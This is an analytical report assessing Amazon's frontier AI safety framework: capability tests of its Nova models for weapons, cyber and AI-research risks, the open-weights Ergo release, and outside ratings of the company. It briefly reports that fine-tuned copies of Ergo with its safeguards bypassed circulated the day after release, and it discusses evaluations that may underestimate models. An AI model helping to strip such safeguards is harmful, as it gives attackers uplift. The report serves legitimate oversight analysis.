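Expert virologists average 22.1% on the virology test, even with internet access. Lite and Premier both scored higher, and Premier had been on sale for nine months when its score came out. Krishna and colleagues gave the experts' average to show how hard the test is, but didn't discuss what it means that the models exceeded it. Answering questions about laboratory problems is not the same as doing the work, so the scores don't show that either model crossed the threshold, but they do make the lack of an uplift study for Premier look more serious.

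Nemesys ran an uplift study of Lite with nearly 800 participants. It concluded that the model stayed below the overall CBRN threshold, but found "a meaningful performance uplift" for radiological weapons, where Lite improved the scientific and technical parts of attack planning. Amazon responded by strengthening its filters and monitoring on those topics.

Both conclusions could be right, since better planning does not mean a novice can reliably build and use a weapon. This is hard to check because Amazon published no success rates, group sizes or baseline, and didn't report whether anyone repeated the study with the new filters.

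Eight hundred participants may not be many for testing four types of weapon, though it is a lot for a study of this kind. Suppose half had the model and half didn't, and about 35% of those without it succeeded. The study would have an 80% chance of detecting an uplift of about 10 percentage points at the usual 5% significance level. If Nemesys split the participants evenly among the four domains, with 100 people in each group, the uplift detectable with the same probability would rise to about 19 points. Tests of that size could easily miss a smaller effect on chemical or biological weapons. By the same reasoning, the radiological effect may have been large if Nemesys tested it this way.

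The cyber tests became more realistic too. Amazon's testers connected Lite to Hack The Box, a training service with simulated company networks and challenges whose solutions aren't public. They first let Lite work alone, then gave it extra context where it had failed, and then had people work with it. They found only a marginal improvement, in cloud security, and no material uplift for moderately skilled attackers in finding and exploiting new vulnerabilities. On the 40 standard challenges, Lite solved four alone and six with guidance. The gains were mostly on easy challenges, and a difference of three challenges could be chance.

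On AI research, Lite failed RE-Bench tasks in basic ways, such as designing a model but not training it. METR again found the model was below the threshold. It relied mainly on transcripts and scores supplied by Amazon, along with information that helped it rule out "severe under-elicitation", meaning that the tests had badly underestimated the model. Amazon also told METR enough to estimate the maximum time it had used Lite internally before release, which is useful to ask about because the framework has no clear rule for internal use.

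The new results don't include the simulations that flagged many Premier agents, though the introduction still lists multi-agent stress tests among the methods.

### Do the results support the verdicts?

Neither report states in advance what score would count as crossing a threshold. In the 2025 report, Krishna and colleagues wrote that the definition of each threshold "is based on results from evaluations". They probably meant that they use the results to decide whether a model has crossed it, but read literally, the sentence means that Amazon sets each threshold after seeing the scores.

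Amazon had reasonable grounds for not setting a fixed cutoff. No benchmark score maps exactly onto the ability to build a weapon, so a cutoff could be badly wrong in either direction. Amazon sent prompts and answers to outside experts for a final judgement, which may be better than relying on a falsely precise number. But it could still set a lower score that triggers further study, without treating that score as the threshold itself. For example, a model that outscores virologists could automatically require an uplift study in biology. Without such a rule, it is hard to imagine a benchmark result that would have obliged Amazon to reach a different verdict on Premier.

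A small improvement over Nova Pro is reassuring only if Pro was well below the threshold, and neither report shows that it was. Amazon also included no scores for rival models.

The testers were uneven in how hard they tried to bring out the models' full capability. They tested Lite at several reasoning levels, with a custom agent and human help. But filters were active in at least some of the Premier tests, and presumably in the Lite study too, since Amazon credited its "existing safety systems" for the result on three of the four weapon types there. Neither report describes a version of the model with its refusals trained away, which would show what a determined attacker might get from it. In the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, Amazon refers readers to the Premier evaluation for its approach to critical capabilities, so there may be no fuller public account.

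None of this matters much for AI research, because both models failed by a wide margin. The verdict on cyberattacks is plausible, though it relies on Amazon's own testers. The verdict on biological weapons is the least well supported, particularly for Premier. When Amazon hosts a model, it can partly make up for weak evidence about the model's capabilities with filters and monitoring, as it did when Nemesys found the radiological uplift.

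### Ergo and open weights

Amazon released Ergo on 1 December 2026, almost a year after Prasad left. Abbeel's Frontier Model Research group built it for programming and long autonomous tasks. It has 1.1 trillion parameters, of which it uses 55 billion at a time, and it handles only text. Amazon calls it a "frontier open-weights model", so the framework should apply to it.

Downloaded copies run without Amazon's filters, and Amazon can't monitor their use or cut off people who misuse them. Amazon's protections against theft no longer matter once the weights are public. Users can also train the model further to weaken the refusals Amazon trained into it, and can try as many times as they like.

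The model's licence is another protection. Gillin (2026) reports in *AWS adds open-weight AI model Ergo for agentic coding and complex workloads* that the licence lets users fine-tune, modify and redistribute the model, subject to an acceptable use policy. The policy forbids users from deliberately bypassing the model's safeguards. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Amazon Ergo* that versions that did this were circulating on Hugging Face, which hosts the download, by the day after the release. Amazon could take legal action against people who break the licence, but that is unlikely to deter someone planning a serious attack.

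The model's size gives some practical protection. Cornelißen noted that the smallest official version takes up 626 gigabytes and needs at least four or eight current data-centre chips, depending on the type of chip. It can't run on a home computer, but a company or criminal group that can rent the hardware could still use it.

It's difficult to see how an open-weight model that had reached a threshold could pass a safeguards evaluation, so the case for releasing Ergo has to depend mainly on what the model can do with its protections removed. Ergo would need to stay below all three thresholds even after hostile fine-tuning. The Nova evaluations would be a poor model for testing that because they were run with filters active.

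In Amazon's launch results, Ergo scored 24.5 on FrontierML, a machine-learning benchmark, compared with 57.5 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which suggests that Ergo is a long way from automating AI research. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a rival open-weight model, beat Ergo on eight of the nine public benchmarks that Amazon reported. If Kimi is also at least as good at dangerous tasks, Ergo may add little to what attackers already have, depending on the baseline used to measure uplift. But these benchmarks cover coding, science and office work, and a model can be unusually good at cyberattacks without leading on any of them.

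No evaluation of Ergo under the framework was publicly known by 5 December 2026, four days after the release. Amazon had called that September for companies to release only safe, fully tested models, so it is reasonable to expect one. At Amazon's earlier pace, a report would come out in February 2027. Amazon could still tighten Nova 2.0 Lite's filters in response to what the testers found, but it has no way to do that for copies of Ergo that people have already downloaded.

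## How have outside observers rated Amazon?

Amazon came joint fifth of 16 companies for keeping the White House commitments, joint sixth of 12 for the quality of its safety framework, and sixth of 13 for transparency. All three ratings are based on what companies disclose and were completed before Amazon released Ergo.

### Conduct under the White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on their wording. A company earned a point for each indicator if it had published enough evidence by 31 December 2024 that it was doing what the indicator describes. Press reports and leaks didn't count. Two scorers worked separately and agreed on 76% of their initial scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

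Amazon earned 20 of the 30 points, or 66.7%, the same as Meta and above the average of 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Apple came last with 13.3%.

| Commitment | Amazon | Average of 16 companies |
|---|---|---|
| Red teaming | 1 of 3 (33%) | 35% |
| Information sharing | 3 of 4 (75%) | 53% |
| Security of model weights | 1 of 3 (33%) | 23% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report weaknesses | 1 of 2 (50%) | 34% |
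| Watermarking | 4 of 4 (100%) | 92% |
| Public reporting | 6 of 7 (86%) | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 3 of 4 (75%) | 55% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 1 of 3 (33%) | 35% |

Some of these points were easy to earn. Amazon got one for audio watermarking because Nova didn't produce audio. Two of its three points for information sharing were for belonging to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association it joined in May 2024, not for evidence that Amazon itself had shared anything. The forum's six members took the top six places, which is a little less impressive because membership itself earned points.

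One score looks too harsh. The scorers found no evidence that Amazon used external red teaming, but elsewhere in the study they note that Amazon reported using it and withheld only the results. Amazon had also told the British government about its outside red-teaming vendors in 2023. An extra point would raise Amazon's score to 70%, ahead of Meta but still behind Microsoft.

The cut-off date matters more, because Amazon published its framework two months later, with details of how it restricts access to models and monitors staff for unusual behaviour. In July 2025 it published some red-teaming results for Nova Premier. Amazon would probably gain points for all of this today, but its rank might not change, because other companies have also published more since 2024.

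Wang and colleagues also report that when eight more companies signed in September 2023, the White House reworded the scope clause to cover models more powerful than the signatory's own most advanced one, so a company can't avoid the promises by trailing its rivals. Amazon had signed the July version, and it is unclear whether the new wording applies to it. The researchers still scored each company on its flagship model, which for Amazon was Nova.

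### The quality of the framework

Amazon at least published a framework on time. Sixteen companies made the Seoul commitments and four more joined later, but only twelve had published a safety policy by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR (2025) had listed the same twelve in March.

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, checked whether the sixteen original signatories had met the specific commitments they made in Seoul. It announced on 19 February 2025 that most had fallen short in some respect, and gave Mistral AI, Meta and xAI as examples. It considered all the companies' risk thresholds vague, and its highest grade was a B-, for Anthropic.

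METR compares companies' safety policies but doesn't grade them, so a place on its list is not an endorsement. METR says the policies set out how a company will evaluate its models for severe risks, and how it will respond with information security, deployment safeguards and accountability practices. Amazon's framework has all of these components. METR is not a completely detached observer, since it gave Amazon feedback on the draft framework and later reviewed some of the Nova tests.

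Amazon's choice of risks is also typical. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* found that frontier AI safety frameworks concentrate on CBRN weapons, cyber capabilities and autonomous behaviour. It criticized many frameworks for not explicitly linking a model's capabilities to possible real-world effects. Amazon mostly avoids this fault, because its weapons and cyber thresholds describe what a person could do with the model's help.

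The main source of scores is SaferAI, a nonprofit that specializes in AI risk management. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. They grouped the criteria into four equally weighted dimensions. Amazon scored 18% overall, the same as Microsoft and the median. Anthropic (34%) and OpenAI (33%) scored highest, and Cohere (8%) scored lowest.

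The last column below gives the score of an imaginary company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion.

| Dimension | Amazon | Median | Best of the twelve, combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 11% | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 16% | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 23% | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 21% | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 18% | 54% |

Amazon did worst on risk identification, where it ranked ninth. This dimension covers how a company decides which dangers to look for. For example, some researchers would add harmful manipulation to Amazon's three domains, and Google DeepMind does cover it. A company may have good reasons to leave it out, but only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% for explaining their exclusions. Amazon suggested that red teaming might reveal new kinds of risk, but no company committed to a process for finding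 them, and none scored above 10% for that.

The gap between what Amazon promises and what its competitors have shown to be possible is widest in governance, and it is probably also easiest to close there. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, whereas some methods for analysing AI risk don't exist yet. Only four companies got meaningful credit for having an executive risk officer or something close to one. Amazon wasn't among them, so its Chief Security Officer's role in receiving warnings evidently wasn't enough to earn that credit.

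The researchers call their benchmark aspirational, and the best company met only a third of it, so 18% should not be read as a failing grade. They also checked whether a framework contained a commitment, not whether the commitment was good, so a company could score well by clearly defining a threshold that is much too high. A company loses points for vague phrases such as "as appropriate", even if it behaves well in practice.

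SaferAI disclosed a possible conflict of interest, having helped to write the framework of G42, which came third. Leaving G42 out would move Amazon up only one place. Anthropic's score is also out of date, because the company replaced the assessed policy in February 2026, while Amazon's framework is apparently unchanged.

### Transparency

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much AI companies disclose, from the data they train on to how people use their models. The latest edition found, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Amazon got 39 points for Nova Premier. The average was 41, raised considerably by IBM's 95, and Midjourney and xAI came last with 14 each.

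Amazon scored 12 points in 2023, the lowest score in any of the three editions, and 41 in 2024. Its score fell slightly in 2025, but the average fell much more, from 58 to 41, so Amazon went from 17 points below average to about 2 below.

These comparisons are rough. Wan and colleagues replaced or rewrote most of the indicators for 2025, leaving only nine unchanged and making several stricter. In 2023 the researchers searched for information themselves, but *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) asked companies to submit reports. Amazon was one of 14 developers that did so, and one of only seven in 2025. Companies that write their own reports tend to score considerably higher, so some of Amazon's rise since 2023 may come from taking part. That part of the rise is still progress, because the reports make new information public.

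Amazon did well in 2025 on practical matters that customers care about, with full marks for describing safeguards they can use and four of five points for its acceptable use policy. It got no points on the size and composition of its training data, basic facts about the model such as the number of parameters, or the model's effects on the economy.

Amazon also scored poorly on training compute, with one point out of nine. Stanford CRFM's *Amazon Transparency Report* quotes the company's answer about the computing power used in the final training run: "We do not disclose compute values publicly." Because Amazon doesn't disclose these figures, outsiders can't tell whether the main duties of California's SB 53 apply to it.

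On risks, Amazon got two points out of five. It missed the point for evaluating a model's risks before release and publishing the results at release. Only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI earned that point. This fits the ten-week gap between Nova Premier's launch and its evaluation. Amazon got credit for naming outside evaluators. It also explained which safeguards address which risks, but didn't give adequate evidence of how well they work.

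Wan and colleagues found that companies selling mainly to businesses are more open than those selling to consumers. Amazon scored far below the other three companies they put in the business group, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs. Its result was more like those of the other Frontier Model Forum members, which all finished in the middle. The researchers suspect that these large companies want to avoid a very low ranking but see little to gain from a high one.

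### Why isn't Amazon in the AI Safety Index?

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the best-known set of grades, does not include Amazon. Seven experts graded nine other companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

The institute mainly selects companies that have the most capable models, or that once did and still invest heavily. For this edition, it used a public leaderboard as it stood on 11 April 2026. It also wants at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. It kept DeepSeek for one more edition although the company's models were no longer in the top ten.

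Amazon's absence therefore doesn't mean it received a low grade. Its models probably ranked too low to be included, judging by Nova's place on LMArena in late 2025. As an American company, it also couldn't qualify by representing a region without stronger candidates.

The omission means that Amazon has not received some of the scrutiny its competitors get. For instance, the panel examines whistleblower protection and how companies monitor their own use of powerful models. Neither SaferAI's study of written frameworks nor the White House study can replace that scrutiny.

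### Why do the scores differ so much?

Scores of 67% in one study and 18% in another can both be correct because the studies measured different things. Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps that met a minimum standard. Stelling and colleagues compared a single document with the practices of industries that have managed dangerous technology for decades.

The three ratings also used different evidence, and none of them reflects the uplift study of Nova 2.0 Lite, which is probably the most serious safety test Amazon has published. It came out too late for the White House study, SaferAI considers only the framework, and the transparency index scored Nova Premier, an earlier model.

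Weighting matters less, but it can change the companies' ranking. In the White House study, a promise with seven indicators counts for more than a promise with two. If all eight promises counted equally, Amazon would drop to 61% and fall behind Meta, at 63%.

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it is hard to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. This is especially true of model weight security, since a company has good reason not to publish every detail of its defences. Amazon runs one of the world's largest cloud businesses and may protect its weights very well, despite getting one point out of three, but outsiders can't confirm it.

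Amazon ranked in the middle in all three studies, which is some evidence that it is average among large developers. This evidence is weaker than three independent results would be, because Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani worked on both the White House study and the transparency index, and the two projects use similar methods.

Amazon has said little in response. It took part in the transparency index, whose researchers let companies contest their initial scores. In 2024 it published an account of how it was keeping the White House promises, and Wang and colleagues relied on that account for many of the points they gave Amazon. Amazon has no known public reply to their study or to SaferAI's. In its report for the OECD, Amazon says it uses its framework to classify the risks of Nova models, but it doesn't address the criticism that the framework is thin.

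### Does a company behind the frontier need less?

Amazon's scores could reasonably be defended on the grounds that a weaker model adds little danger when stronger ones are already available, though Amazon doesn't seem to have argued this publicly. A company with weaker models might sensibly spend its safety budget on filters and testing, and leave risk officers and elaborate audits to the companies with the strongest models. SaferAI makes no allowance for this and holds Cohere to the same criteria as OpenAI.

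Wang and colleagues offer some support for treating companies differently. They argue that governments should tailor commitments to a company's role in the industry, since it makes little sense to demand strict protection of model weights from a company that hardly develops models. They don't propose tailoring commitments to how good a company's models are. Amazon develops models, hosts them and sells other companies' models, so tailoring by role might well give it more duties.

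The defence is weak mainly because danger doesn't depend only on a model's rank. Wan and colleagues note that by 2025 several companies had said they needed safeguards to reduce biological risks to an acceptable level before releasing a model. A developer that stays a year behind the leaders will eventually reach the same level of capability. Even Nova 2.0 Lite had outscored expert virologists on one test.

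Measuring risk against competitors also lets standards slip across the industry, as Stelling and colleagues warn. And the comparison isn't valid if the competitor keeps its model behind filters while Amazon releases its model's weights.

A framework is also supposed to prepare a company for models it hasn't built yet. Amazon spent much of 2026 trying to catch up, and in its report for the OECD it had already said that Nova models "deliver frontier intelligence". Amazon could reasonably put off the most expensive security measures until its models need them, provided it said in advance what would trigger them. Naming an executive with the power to stop a launch costs very little by comparison, and it is much easier to do before the company faces a launch it may need to stop.
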